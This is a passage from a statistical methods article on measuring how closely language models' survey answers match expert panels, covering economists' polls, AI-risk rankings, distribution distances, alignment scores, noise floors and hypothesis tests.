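The economists gave the most common answer 52.4% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models did. A higher score doesn't make a model a better economist, because a model that gave the most common answer every time would score 100% while providing no information about the economists who disagreed.

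The models' answers were also distributed very differently from the economists'. The models answered "Strongly agree" in 0.1% of cases, compared with 13.1% for the economists, or 16.0% excluding abstentions. Pearson's correlation can't show this difference, because a model that rarely gives the top answer can still give higher answers where the economists do.

Gürdal and Torul think the training that makes models cautious causes the gap. They may be right, but the comparison exaggerates it. The 13.1% includes every economist who chose "Strongly agree" when most colleagues chose something milder. A model that answers once per proposition and always picks the most common answer would never reproduce those minority votes. A fairer benchmark would be the share of propositions on which "Strongly agree" was the economists' most common answer.

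The models did worse where the economists disagreed. When the standard deviation of the economists' answers was one scale point higher, the models' average distance from the most common answer was 0.43 points higher. The models had also seemed to do worse on recent propositions, but about three quarters of that trend disappeared after adjusting for the economists' disagreement and uncertainty, and the rest could easily be chance.

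The measure itself produces part of the link between error and disagreement. When experts are split almost evenly, one vote can decide which answer counts as correct, as it can with the median, and a model that picks "Agree" instead of "Disagree" is then two points off. The link is still a reason for caution with surveys on AI risk, where experts usually disagree.

The correlation of 0.78 is also less impressive than it looks, because the best model would correlate less with a typical economist than with the panel's mean. Pairs of economists had an average correlation of 0.374. By the same reasoning as for √W, a model that reproduced the panel's mean exactly would have a correlation of about √0.374, or 0.61, with a typical economist. For a model whose correlation with the mean is 0.78, the figure would be about 0.78 × 0.61, or 0.48. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all the economists'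 answers vary equally, but it is a better measure than 0.78 of how closely the best model resembles an expert. Pairs of models had an average correlation of 0.653, so they resembled one another much more than the economists did.

To test whether models agree more with particular schools of economists, Gürdal and Torul rightly compared each model's answer with each economist's answer on the same proposition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.8 percentage points more likely to match economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favor markets, than economists outside the main schools. The figure was 1.9 points for economists from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. GPT-5.2 showed almost no difference between the two schools. In a survey on AI risk, the same test could show whether models agree more with safety researchers than with other experts.

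### Distributions from written reasons

A model that answers "Agree" may give reasons that sound much more certain than that answer. To measure this mismatch, Gürdal and Torul adapted semantic similarity rating, which Maier and colleagues developed for free-text answers. The method turns text into a distribution over the answer options.

First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five reference statements for each proposition, one justifying each option. An embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, then processed these statements and the reasons that the 15 models had given. Finally, the researchers calculated the similarity s between a model's reasons and each of the five statements, and gave option k the probability

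exp(s_k / 0.01) / Σ exp(s_j / 0.01)

where the sum runs over all five options. The small divisor makes the result very sensitive. If the reasons have a similarity of 0.71 to the "Agree" statement and 0.70 to the "Strongly agree" statement, "Agree" gets 2.7 times the probability.

The table compares the results with the models' actual choices. The economists' column leaves out abstentions.

| Answer | Economists | Models' choices | Models' reasons |
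|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 3.8% | 2.7% | 13.9% |
| Disagree | 14.1% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| Uncertain | 25.6% | 12.5% | 18.7% |
| Agree | 40.6% | 59.9% | 24.2% |
| Strongly agree | 16.0% | 0.1% | 22.3% |

A noisy measure would explain these results at least as well as Gürdal and Torul's conclusion that the models' reasoning reveals conviction that doesn't show in their choices. The last column isn't far from 20% for every option, which is what the method would produce if it could not distinguish between the options. The reasons also matched the economists less well than the choices did. The highest correlation with the economists' mean was 0.78 for choices but 0.57 for reasons, and the highest rate of exact matches fell from 65% to 38%.

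The method is also partly circular, as Gürdal and Torul acknowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reference statements and was one of the models tested, so its reasons may resemble the statements simply because the same model wrote both. Any advantage this gave Claude was too small to put it first, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasons correlated more strongly with the economists' mean (0.57 compared with 0.52).

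The obvious alternative is to have a language model read the reasons and assign a rating, but this can also be circular if the model rates its own text. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, compared the two approaches on short texts with a known intended rating. Semantic similarity found the exact rating in 65–67% of cases with the main embedding model and 77% with another, while Claude found it in 87% when asked directly. Using a method independent of the model therefore reduced accuracy considerably. The wording of the reference statements made an even larger difference, as everyday language was 29 percentage points more accurate than formal survey language.

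Comments written by experts in each camp would make better reference statements for AI risk. Even with these statements, the resulting distribution describes how ambiguous one piece of text is. A model's reasons can fall halfway between "Agree" and "Disagree" without implying that half the experts hold each view.

### When order is the question

Rank correlation is the right tool when someone has to decide which risks to deal with first. One example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can revise their own. The experts picked their top three concerns from a list of 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, they also divided 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to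 catastrophic, over the next five years.

The percentages depend heavily on the study's definitions of those levels. "Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in financial losses. According to the study, small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below a 10% chance of catastrophe. A model using a stricter definition of catastrophe could give much lower percentages and still rank the risks usefully.

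These were the five most severe risks if companies and governments take no new measures:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The mean severities are nearly tied, so a model shouldn't lose much for getting their order wrong. In a ranking of 24 risks without ties, a model that reversed the top five and matched the rest would have a Spearman coefficient of 0.98 over the full list but −1 over the top five alone. The experts' own two columns have a coefficient of only 0.67 with each other.

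Expert rankings also depend on the question asked. MIT's *Severity & Concern* presents separate rankings for concern and severity. Overreliance on AI came 8th when all the experts picked their top three concerns, but 20th by severity. A model's ranking should be compared with the expert ranking for the same question.

For individual experts, the top-three picks are easier to use because everyone chose from the same 24 risks. Each expert's ranking has three risks tied at the top and 21 tied below. For two such rankings, Spearman's coefficient and Kendall's τ-b are equal and depend only on how many picks the model and the expert share. Both are −0.14 for no shared picks, 0.24 for one, 0.62 for two and 1 for all three.

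The severity ratings are harder to use because different experts rated different risks, with between 34 and 163 experts rating each one. A researcher can correlate a model's ratings with an expert's only over the risks that the expert rated, which may be few. The overall ranking also partly reflects who works on which risk. If people who study misaligned AI are more pessimistic than people who study discrimination, misalignment will rank higher even if each group would have given both risks the same rating.

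### Comparing a model with each expert

The best practice is to correlate the model's ranking with each expert's, or with each camp's average, and report the spread of the coefficients. Defining the camps from another part of the survey, such as the kind of answers that formed Field's two clusters, avoids basing them on the same rankings used to score the model.

The researcher should also keep the model's runs separate. If a model ranks the items A, B, C, D in half its runs and D, B, C, A in the other half, averaging the runs puts B first, which the model never did. The table shows the Spearman coefficients between each run and each expert, and between each pair of runs, for that model and two others.

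| Model | Runs compared with experts | Runs compared with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the average ranking every time | All 0.32 | All 1 |
| Gives A, B, C, D every time | Half 1, half −0.8 | All 1 |
| Alternates between the two camps' rankings | Half 1, half −0.8 | Half 1, half −0.8 |

When we compare the experts with one another, about half the coefficients are 1 and half are −0.8. The first column is therefore enough to identify the model that agrees with no one, but only the second column can distinguish a model that represents one camp from a model that represents both. Neither column would change if every model gave probabilities ten times too low, so a study that collected probabilities should also compare their levels, for example with a distance between the whole distributions.

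## Distances between distributions

The average model matches the example panel's mean exactly, and a model that swaps the sizes of the two camps exactly matches the panel's standard deviation. A distance between distributions compares all the answers at once, so only a model that reproduces the panel's whole distribution can score a perfect 0.

Three of the usual distances (total variation, Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon) compare only how common each answer is among the experts and in the model's output. The Wasserstein and Cramér distances also take into account how far apart the answers are. In the formulas below, p(x) is the share of experts who answer x, and q(x) is the share of the model's answers that are x.

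### Comparing shares

The total variation distance is

½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The majority model always answers 2%, while 60% of the panel's experts answer 2% and 40% answer 50%. The distance is therefore ½ × (0.4 + 0.4), or 0.4, which means that 40% of the model's answers would have to change to match the panel. The sum is halved because it counts each changed answer twice, once at 2% and once at 50%.

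The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x) / q(x))

For each answer, the logarithm is the number of doublings from the model's share to the experts' share. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the experts, measured in bits. On the example panel, 40% of the experts give an answer that the majority model never gives. The ratio for that answer is 0.4 to 0, so the divergence is infinite.

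If we swap p and q, the sum averages over the model's answers instead. The majority model always answers 2%, compared with 60% of the panel, so that answer is 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as common in the model as on the panel. The divergence is the base-2 logarithm of 1.67, which is 0.74 bits. The 50% answer adds nothing to this sum because the model never gives it.

Only KL(p, q), which averages over the experts' answers, heavily penalizes a model for leaving out a minority. KL(q, p) penalizes a model for giving answers that no expert gave. The spread model scores 1.84 bits on KL(p, q) and infinity on KL(q, p). The majority model shows the opposite pattern, so the choice of direction decides which model looks better. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) averages over the human answers, which is also the right choice for a panel divided into camps.

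Researchers often avoid infinite values by replacing zero shares with a small number, but the choice of that number largely determines the result. If the majority model answered 50% in one run out of 100, KL(p, q) would be 1.7 bits. If it did so in one run out of a million, KL(p, q) would be 7.0 bits, although no user would notice the difference.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

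JS = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

For the majority model, m has 80% of its answers at 2% and 20% at 50%. The panel's divergence from m is 0.15 bits and the model's is 0.32, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is their average, is 0.24 bits. It can't be infinite, because m includes every answer that either side gives. If a coin toss decides whether you see an expert's answer or a model's, the divergence is the amount of information the answer gives you about its source. The average model always answers 21.2% and no expert does, so you can always tell the source from the answer, and the divergence is 1 bit, the maximum.

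### Counting how far answers move

W1 is the Wasserstein distance in its simplest form, the least average distance that answers must move. When all the answers lie on one scale, nobody has to search for the cheapest set of moves. *ChronoCulture* (2026), a study of models' cultural awareness across time, uses the standard shortcut:

W1 = Σ |F_p(x_j) − F_q(x_j)| × (x_(j+1) − x_j)

Here x_1, x_2 and so on are the distinct answers in increasing order, and F_p and F_q are the shares of the experts' and the model's answers at or below each one. With the average model, 60% of the experts' answers and none of the model's are at or below 2%, so the gap between F_p and F_q is 0.6 from 2% to 21.2%. From 21.2% to 50% the gap is 0.4. W1 is 0.6 × 19.2 + 0.4 × 28.8, or 23.0 percentage points.

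W2 squares the distances, averages them and takes the root. If the experts and the model have given the same number of answers, n, the cheapest plan pairs the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on:

W2 = √(Σ (x_i − y_i)² / n)

where x_i and y_i are now the i-th lowest answers of the experts and the model. For the majority model, 60 of 100 pairs are identical and 40 are 48 points apart, so W2 is √(0.4 × 48²), or 30.4. W1 for the same pairs is 0.4 × 48, or 19.2. W2 is larger because squaring makes long moves expensive.

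The Cramér distance squares the gap between the cumulative shares instead of the distance moved:

C = ∫ (F_p(x) − F_q(x))² dx

Some writers take the square root of this. For the majority model, the gap is 0.4 from 2% to 50%, so C is 0.4² × 48, or 7.7 points.

The Cramér distance also equals the average distance between an expert's answer and a model's answer, minus half the average distance between two experts' answers and half the average distance between two of the model's answers. Averaging the errors of single answers made the two-camp model look worse than the majority model, and the subtraction corrects this. For the two-camp model, all three average distances are 23.0, so its Cramér distance is 23.0 − 11.5 − 11.5 = 0.

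### The four models compared

The table gives every model's distance from the example panel. The first five columns of numbers are in percentage points.

| Invented model | Mean | Median | W1 | W2 | Cramér | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average model | 0 | 19.2 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 11.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority model | 19.2 | 0 | 19.2 | 30.4 | 7.7 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Spread model | 4.8 | 24 | 10.7 | 14.0 | 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
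| Two-camp model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Excluding the two-camp model, the average model is best on the mean. The majority model is best on the median, total variation and Jensen-Shannon, and the spread model is best on W1, W2 and the Cramér distance. A researcher comparing only these three models could therefore call any of them the closest to the experts, depending on the metric.

For a model that always gives the same answer, W1 equals the average absolute error and W2 equals the square root of the average squared error. W1 is smallest when that answer is the panel's median, and W2 is smallest when it is the panel's mean. This is why the majority model has a lower W1 than the average model but a higher W2.

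The spread model's success is more troubling, because five sevenths of its answers are between 2% and 50%, where the panel has no experts. These answers help its score because none is very far from a camp. Under the optimal transport plan, less than 3% of the spread model's answers have to move more than 24 points, while 40% of the majority model's have to move 48. W1 and W2 treat an answer of 26% as half right about each camp, although no expert on the panel gave that answer.

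W2 gives the most weight to long moves. The model that swaps the sizes of the two camps has a total variation distance of only 0.2. Its W1 is 9.6, slightly better than the spread model's, but its W2 is 21.5, much worse than the spread model's 14.0. Even a model with a 55–45 split has a W2 of 10.7, because correcting a small error in the size of a camp means moving a few answers all the way to the other camp. W2 is therefore a poor choice for researchers who mainly want to know whether a model reproduces the camps.

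Total variation and Jensen-Shannon fail in a different way, because they don't account for how close two different answers are. Suppose a model answers 3% in 60% of runs and 49% in the other 40%. It closely matches the panel, and its W1 and W2 are both 1 point. But none of its answers is exactly the same as one of the panel's, so its total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence are both 1, as bad as the average model's. The same thing would happen with real data, because Kauk averaged each model's five runs, which can produce figures such as 8.6% that few people would write down.

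The usual remedy is to group the answers into bins, but the result then depends on where the bins start and how wide they are. With bins of 0–9%, 10–19% and so on, 3% lands in the same bin as 2%, but 49% and 50% land in different ones, and the total variation distance is 0.4. Bins centered on the round numbers, such as 45–54%, reduce it to 0. Wide bins can hide large differences. If the lowest bin runs from 0 to 25%, the average model's 21.2% counts as agreement with the 60 experts who said 2%.

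*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out that total variation is a special case of the Wasserstein distance in which every move counts as 1, however far it goes. Choosing between total variation and W1 therefore means judging how much worse a large error is than a small one. For probabilities of extinction, a metric should give some credit for near misses, but W1 also gives credit for misses of 24 points. Reporting W1 next to a binned total variation distance would reveal both the spread model and the near miss.

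### The alignment score

Most current practice goes back to Santurkar and colleagues, who chose W1 because poll answers usually have an order. If everybody answers "A great deal", a model that always says "A fair amount" is closer than one that always says "Not at all", but total variation and Kullback-Leibler would rate the two as equally wrong. They turned W1 into an alignment score, which they average over all the questions:

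alignment = 1 − W1 / (N − 1)

If the answer options are numbered 1 to N, the largest possible W1 is N − 1, which occurs when all the people choose the option at one end and the model always chooses the one at the other. The score is 1 minus the ratio of W1 to its largest possible value, so a perfect match scores 1. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the largest W1 is 100 points, so the average model's W1 of 23 points gives a score of 0.77.

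The score of 0.77 for a model that agrees with nobody is close to what a model can get without knowing anything about the panel. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100% would score 0.71, and every fixed answer from 0 to 50% scores between 0.71 and 0.81. A model that always said 0% would score 0.79, more than the average model. For comparison, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports that its best model, GPT-5, averaged 0.86 across countries on a survey of people's values. Dividing by the largest possible distance makes the scores look high because hardly any real comparison comes near that maximum.

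Santurkar and colleagues made the score much easier to interpret by adding human comparisons. Each of their 60 demographic groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most of the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. But such comparisons can make a model look better than it should when a panel is divided into camps. On the example panel, the 40 experts who say 50% score 0.71 against the whole panel, so by this standard the average model represents the panel better than those 40 experts do.

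In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked three models to play people of a given country, sex, age and education and rate how important God is in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. Among surveyed American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% had answered 10. The Polish model Bielik, playing such a man, answered 5 in 90% of its replies. W1 between the two sets of answers, divided by its maximum of 9, was 0.365, which gives an alignment score of 0.635.

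W1 is large here, since the average answer would have to move by 3.3 steps. But a model that always answers 5 is never more than five steps from anyone's answer, so its normalized distance can't exceed 5/9, or 0.56, for any group, while a model that always answers 10 could score anything from 0 to 1. If developers used W1 to choose between models for many different groups, it would tend to favor models that answer near the middle of the scale.

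### Other distances and combinations

Later studies have kept a score from 0 to 1 but changed the distance. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) generalized the alignment score to any distance divided by its maximum. It used W1 for ordered answers and the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, for unordered ones. Yang tested reward models, which score other models' outputs during training. The alignment scores depended mostly on which reward model was tested. The ranking of demographic groups from best to worst represented was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between reward models. This suggests that a finding about which group a model is closest to is more likely to carry over to other models than a finding about how close it is.

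Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared models with public opinion in Asia. Their main metrics were the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance,

H = √(1 − Σ √(p(x) q(x)))

which also ignores how far apart the answers are. It gives the average model 1, the majority model 0.47 and the spread model 0.68, the same order as Jensen-Shannon.

The study's conclusion that models represent religious opinion worse than other opinion depends on the metric. GPT-4o mini's alignment score fell from 95.2% on non-religious questions to about 90.2% on religious ones, but its Jensen-Shannon divergence improved by only 0.004 and its Hellinger distance worsened by only 0.008. Gemini 2.5 Flash's alignment score fell by about five points, while both other metrics improved slightly.

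For Llama 3.2 in Taiwan, the same study lists an alignment score of 0.95, which would mean an almost perfect match, next to a Jensen-Shannon value of 0.88 for English prompts, which would mean an almost total mismatch. The two figures can't describe the same answers to ordinary survey questions. With five ordered options, a score of 0.95 means a W1 of 0.2 steps. Every answer that changes moves at least one step, so at most 20% of answers differ, which limits the Jensen-Shannon divergence to 0.2 or less. The two figures probably cover different questions, so readers shouldn't treat them as two measures of the same result.

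Merzlyakova and colleagues averaged the normalized W1 and the Jensen-Shannon distance because only about 40% of their poll questions had clearly ordered options. W1 imposes an order on the options in the other questions, while Jensen-Shannon ignores the order where it exists and is sensitive to options that few people choose.

However, equal weights don't give the two parts equal influence. On the example panel, the combination gives 0.62 for the average model, 0.34 for the majority model and 0.41 for the spread model. This ranks the models in the same order as the Jensen-Shannon distance alone, because the Jensen-Shannon distances range from 0.49 to 1 and the normalized W1 values only from 0.11 to 0.23. In the study, the Jensen-Shannon part supplied about two thirds of the total for free-text answers. Reporting the two distances separately would be more informative.

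Rare answers matter even more in the chi-square divergence, which Giarimpampa and colleagues used alongside Jensen-Shannon to compare models with security experts:

χ² = Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / q(x)

Suppose the experts are the reference group in the denominator. If 50% of them choose an option and 60% of the model's answers do, that option adds 0.02 to the total. If 1% of them choose it and 11% of the model's answers do, the same ten-point error adds 1. This sensitivity could help detect a model that exaggerates a fringe view, but on a small panel the result may depend on whether one expert or two chose that option.

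### How far the models are from the researchers

The means and standard deviations published in Kauk's comparison of 241 models with 1,321 AI researchers set lower limits on both Wasserstein distances. Moving answers by a given average distance can't change their mean by more than that distance. The two means are 16.2% and 10.2%, so W1 is at least 6.0 percentage points.

For W2, there is a stronger limit. For any pairing of the two sets, the average squared distance equals the square of the difference in means, plus both variances, minus twice the covariance of the paired answers. The covariance can't exceed the product of the standard deviations, so

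W2² ≥ (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

The means differ by 6.0 points and the standard deviations, 23.0 and 4.6, differ by 18.4, so W2 is at least √(6.0² + 18.4²), or about 19.3 points. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) gives the multidimensional form of this lower bound, called the Gelbrich distance. *Distributionally robust LMI synthesis for LTI systems* (2025) notes that the bound equals W2 when both distributions are normal. The researchers' answers are far from normally distributed, so W2 is probably higher than the bound.

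About 90% of the squared limit on W2 comes from the difference in spread and 10% from the difference in means. Averaging each model's five runs slightly exaggerates the difference in spread. Using the estimated standard deviation of single runs, 5.8 points, lowers the limit on W2 to 18.2.

The limit on W1 is much further from the likely value. W1 equals the difference in means only if every answer moves in the same direction, but here the models' lower answers would have to move down and their higher ones up. Using a bell curve for the models and, for the researchers, the one-peaked Beta curve that matched the 2023 survey's mean and standard deviation, we estimate W1 at about 12 or 13 points, which gives an alignment score of about 0.87. That is as good as GPT-5's average of 0.86 on people's values, even though the models reproduce hardly any of the researchers' disagreement. Both sets of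 individual answers are public, so anyone can calculate W1 exactly.

### Percentage points or log-odds

Converting the answers to log-odds changes the Wasserstein and Cramér distances because it stretches the low end of the scale. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon stay the same, as long as any bins contain the same answers as before.

The choice of scale can have a large effect. If one model always puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and another always says 10%, their W1 distances from the example panel are nearly equal in percentage points, at 21.1 and 20.8, but are 4.6 and 1.9 in log-odds. In percentage points, it hardly matters which answer a model gives, because both are about equally far from the 40 experts who say 50%. In log-odds, the difference between 0.1% and 10% is larger than the difference between 10% and 50%.

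The invented models stay in the same order when W1 is measured in log-odds, with 1.2 for the spread model, 1.6 for the majority model and 2.1 for the average model. But the step from 2% to 10% accounts for almost two thirds of the spread model's distance in log-odds, compared with about a third in percentage points.

A single answer of 0% makes a distance in log-odds infinite unless the model also gives such answers, so the rule for replacing zeros matters here too. Suppose 5% of the experts answer 0% and are paired with model answers of around 3%. Replacing the zeros with 0.0001% instead of 0.1% adds about 0.35 to W1. The effect on W2 is larger, since these experts alone would make it at least 0.8 with 0.1% and at least 2.3 with 0.0001%.

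Kauk's chart of the answers uses a log scale and puts everything at or below 0.1%, including zeros, at the bottom of the axis. The same floor would be sensible for calculating distances, because few people can distinguish between risks smaller than that. It should apply to the model's answers too, since otherwise an answer of 0.01% would look further from a zero than it should. If a result changes when the floor moves from 0.1% to 0.01%, it depends mainly on the zeros. The published means and standard deviations don't solve this problem, because the average log-odds can't be calculated from the average percentage.

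### The noise floor

Even a perfect model would rarely score exactly 0 against a survey, because a survey reaches only some of the experts. The noise floor is the distance expected by chance between two random samples from the same group of experts.

In a hypothetical large population of experts, 60% answer 2% and 40% answer 50%. If we draw two random groups of 50, the difference between their shares answering 50% has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 0.098. The average size of this difference, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.078. W1 is the size of the difference multiplied by the 48 points between the two answers, so it averages about 3.8 points.

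About one pair of groups in twenty differs by 9.6 points or more. The spread model's W1 is 10.7, so on a panel of this size, W1 alone could only just distinguish the model from another sample of the experts. Total variation would distinguish them easily, since its floor is 0.078 and the spread model scores 0.71. With real answers, the floor for total variation would be higher, because two groups seldom give exactly the same numbers. The floor for W2 is about 12 points, not far below the spread model's 14.0.

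The floor is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. For groups of 660, half the number of researchers who answered the extinction question in 2023, the same population would give a floor of about 1 point of W1. The gap of at least 6 points between the models and the researchers is therefore too large to be sampling noise. For groups of seven, the probable number of safety researchers in Field's survey, the floor would be about 10 points, so we could learn very little from a comparison with such a small group.

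With real data, the population's distribution is unknown, but a researcher can split the respondents into random halves and measure the distance between the halves. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, did this 2,000 times with 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. On a scale of belief in a just world, the halves differed by a normalized W1 of 0.05 on average, with 95% of splits between 0.02 and 0.09. Cummins then had models simulate the same people in 252 ways, varying the model, its settings, the personal details in the prompt and how the questions were presented. These simulations differed from the human answers by 0.19 on average, with the middle 95% between 0.04 and 0.36.

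A few of the setups did as well as a second group of people, but choosing one because of that result would be risky. Success on this scale hardly predicted success on the other, which measured gut feelings about two racial groups (the correlation was 0.12 and could easily be zero). A researcher who tried enough setups would probably find one that matched an expert survey on AI risk, but it might fail on the next question.

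Split halves also make the comparison slightly too easy for the model because smaller samples are noisier. Each half had about 42 people, while the full comparison used all 85 people and up to 85 simulated answers. A fair floor for the full comparison would be about 0.035 instead of 0.05.

The Cramér distance has a simpler correction for noise than W1 does. If we calculate it from average distances between pairs of answers, and never pair an answer with itself, a perfect model scores 0 on average whatever the size of the panel, though some results will be slightly below 0.

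### Bootstrap intervals and baselines

A bootstrap interval shows how much a distance depends on who happened to respond. The researcher randomly draws a new sample from the actual respondents, allowing repeats, recalculates the distance, and does this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Czolgowski and Iyasele did this 1,000 times for each of their 63 demographic groups. The intervals were about 0.30 wide for groups of around ten people and less than 0.05 wide for groups of more than 300. To find the groups that a model represented worst, they ranked groups by the lower end of the interval, so that a small group couldn't top the list by chance alone.

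Their intervals treat the model's 100 answers per group as fixed, which leaves out the variation between runs. Merzlyakova and colleagues instead resampled the questions, and *Beyond Averages* (2026) resampled the 12 promotional conditions in a marketing survey. Such intervals show how the result might change with other questions or conditions, but little about how it might change with other respondents. A study of the extinction question alone has only one question, so it has to resample the experts and the model's runs.

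An interval for a distance should be compared with the noise floor rather than with zero, because a distance is never negative and sampling noise pushes it upwards. Merzlyakova and colleagues report that all their distances differ significantly from zero, but a perfect model's distances usually would too.

*Beyond Averages* adds two reference points at the other end. One is a prediction that spreads answers evenly over the scale, as if nothing were known. The other pools the human answers from all conditions and predicts that same distribution for every condition. A model that can't beat the pooled prediction has not shown that it responds to differences between conditions. The same check would suit the three wordings of the extinction question, where a model should have to beat the pooled answers before anyone credits it with reproducing the effect of mentioning loss of control.

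### Replacing distances with a hypothesis test

Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, propose that distances no longer be used to measure a match. They argue that the choice of distance is arbitrary and that there is no objective standard for what counts as a large one. They also object that W1 requires a meaningful distance between the options, which many multiple-choice questions lack. This objection doesn't apply to the extinction question, where the answers are numbers.

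Their alternative tests whether the people's and the model's answers could have come from the same distribution. It measures the difference between the two sets of answers, then pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the difference again. After many random splits, the p-value is the share that produce a larger difference than the original one. A small p-value suggests that the two sets of answers came from different distributions.

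The study used two measures of difference. One resembles the chi-square statistic and compares the number of answers at each option. The other is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, whose significance was tested with a standard formula instead of by randomly reshuffling the answers. The study applied both measures to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which simulated demographic groups on 498 divisive questions from US polls. With the chi-square measure and a 5% threshold, the test rejected a match between the simulated and human answers on at least 75% of the questions for every group, compared with about 5% expected for a perfect model.

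The test also rejected the match more often on questions where people disagreed more. With the chi-square measure, it did so for about 35% of groups on the least divisive questions and nearly 100% on the most divisive. This pattern would be expected from a model that gives nearly the same answer every time, because its answers can match a group's only where most people agree. The percentages provide little evidence about current models, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was already old in 2025 and a one-line instruction to answer as a member of a group is a weak form of simulation.

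The test still requires an arbitrary choice of how to measure difference. Suppose six experts answer 2%, four answer 50%, and we run the average model ten times. The largest gap between the cumulative shares is 0.6, just below the threshold of 0.61 that the paper's formula gives for groups of this size. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test therefore doesn't reject the model, even though it has no answer in common with the experts, while the chi-square measure strongly rejects it.

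The result also depends on the number of answers. Take a model that answers 2% in 55% of runs and 50% in the other 45%, which describes the example panel well. With 100 experts and 100 runs that match these shares exactly, the chi-square p-value is about 0.47, so the model passes. With 1,321 of each, the p-value is about 0.01 and the model fails, although neither the model nor the experts have changed. Runs are easy to add, so a researcher can make such a failure more likely by asking the model more often.

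A p-value helps rule out chance, but it can't be used to rank the four invented models or to show what is wrong with any of them. With 100 experts and 100 runs, both tests would reject the average model, the majority model and the spread model. A researcher who wants a verdict can instead set in advance the largest distance that would still count as a match, such as the distance between two halves of the panel, and test whether the model's distance is below it. More data then makes it easier for a good model to pass. Choosing the metric and the limit still requires judgment, but readers can see both choices and dispute them.

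## Mixture models

A single distance doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. W1 is about the same for the spread model, which mostly gives answers that no expert gave, as for a model whose only mistake is to swap the sizes of the two camps.

A mixture model treats the experts' answers as coming from two or more groups, and describes each group by its share of the experts, its center and its width. A researcher can then check separately whether a language model gives answers from each group, whether those answers are centered where the experts' answers are, and whether each group's share of the model's answers matches its share of the experts.

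| Model | Both camps? | Centers (experts: 2% and 50%) | Shares (experts: 60% and 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model | Neither | One group at 21.2% | – |
| Majority model | Only the low camp | 2% | 100% |
| Spread model | No separate camps | One wide group around 26% | – |
| Answers 3% and 49% | Yes | Each one point off | Right |
| Swaps the camps' sizes | Yes | Right | 40% and 60% |
| Two-camp model | Yes | Right | Right |

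### Two overlapping camps

Real experts in the same camp give different answers, so a more realistic panel should let answers vary within each camp. Suppose a "smooth panel" draws 60% of its answers from a Beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 19 (mean 5%) and the other 40% from one with a = 5 and b = 5 (mean 50%). The standard deviation is 4.8 percentage points in the low camp and 15.1 in the high camp.

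If x is an answer written as a fraction, the height of the combined curve at x is

0.6 × 19(1 − x)^18 + 0.4 × 630x^4(1 − x)^4

This height is the density. A density of 0.98 at 50% means that about 0.98% of the experts' answers fall in a range one percentage point wide around 50%.

| Answer | Density | Probability that the expert is in the low camp |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.53 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.73 | 0.99 |
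| 20% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 23% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The smooth panel's mean is 23%, just above the lowest point between the two peaks, at about 22%. A language model that always gave the experts' mean would give one of the rarest answers between those peaks.

The last column is the probability that an answer came from the low camp, calculated as the low camp's part of the density divided by the total. At 23%, the low camp contributes 0.10 and the high camp 0.25, so the probability is 0.10/0.35, or 0.29. An answer of 10% is nearly certain to come from the low camp, even though it is twice that camp's mean, because answers from the high camp are hardly ever that low.

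These probabilities depend on each camp's share of the experts as well as the shape of its distribution. If the survey had recruited 40% of its experts from the low camp and 60% from the high one, an expert who answers 20% would belong to the low camp with probability 0.36 instead of 0.55, even though their views had not changed.

### Fitting the camps step by step

With real data, we don't know the camps' shares and shapes in advance, or who belongs to which camp. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts with a guess at the shares and shapes and uses it to calculate how likely each expert is to belong to each camp. It then recalculates the shares and shapes from those probabilities, and repeats both steps.

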